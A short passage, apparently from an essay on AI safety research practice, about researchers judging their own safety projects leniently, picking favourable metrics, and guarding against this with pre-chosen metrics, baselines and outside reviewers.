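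Researchers also have reasons to be lenient. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and that describing a project in terms of safety can help it win a grant.

Measurements make it harder for researchers to judge their own projects leniently, but they don't prevent it. In Wang and colleagues' data, one metric has a correlation of 0.16 with capability and another has 0.71, so a researcher who wanted a low correlation could have picked the first. On the main metric of the same benchmark, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested. Researchers can guard against lenient judgments by choosing the metric, the models and a well-tuned baseline before they see any results. They can also ask someone with no stake in the project to look for its best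 commercial use. An outsider is more likely to try hard, but asking one means telling another person about the idea.
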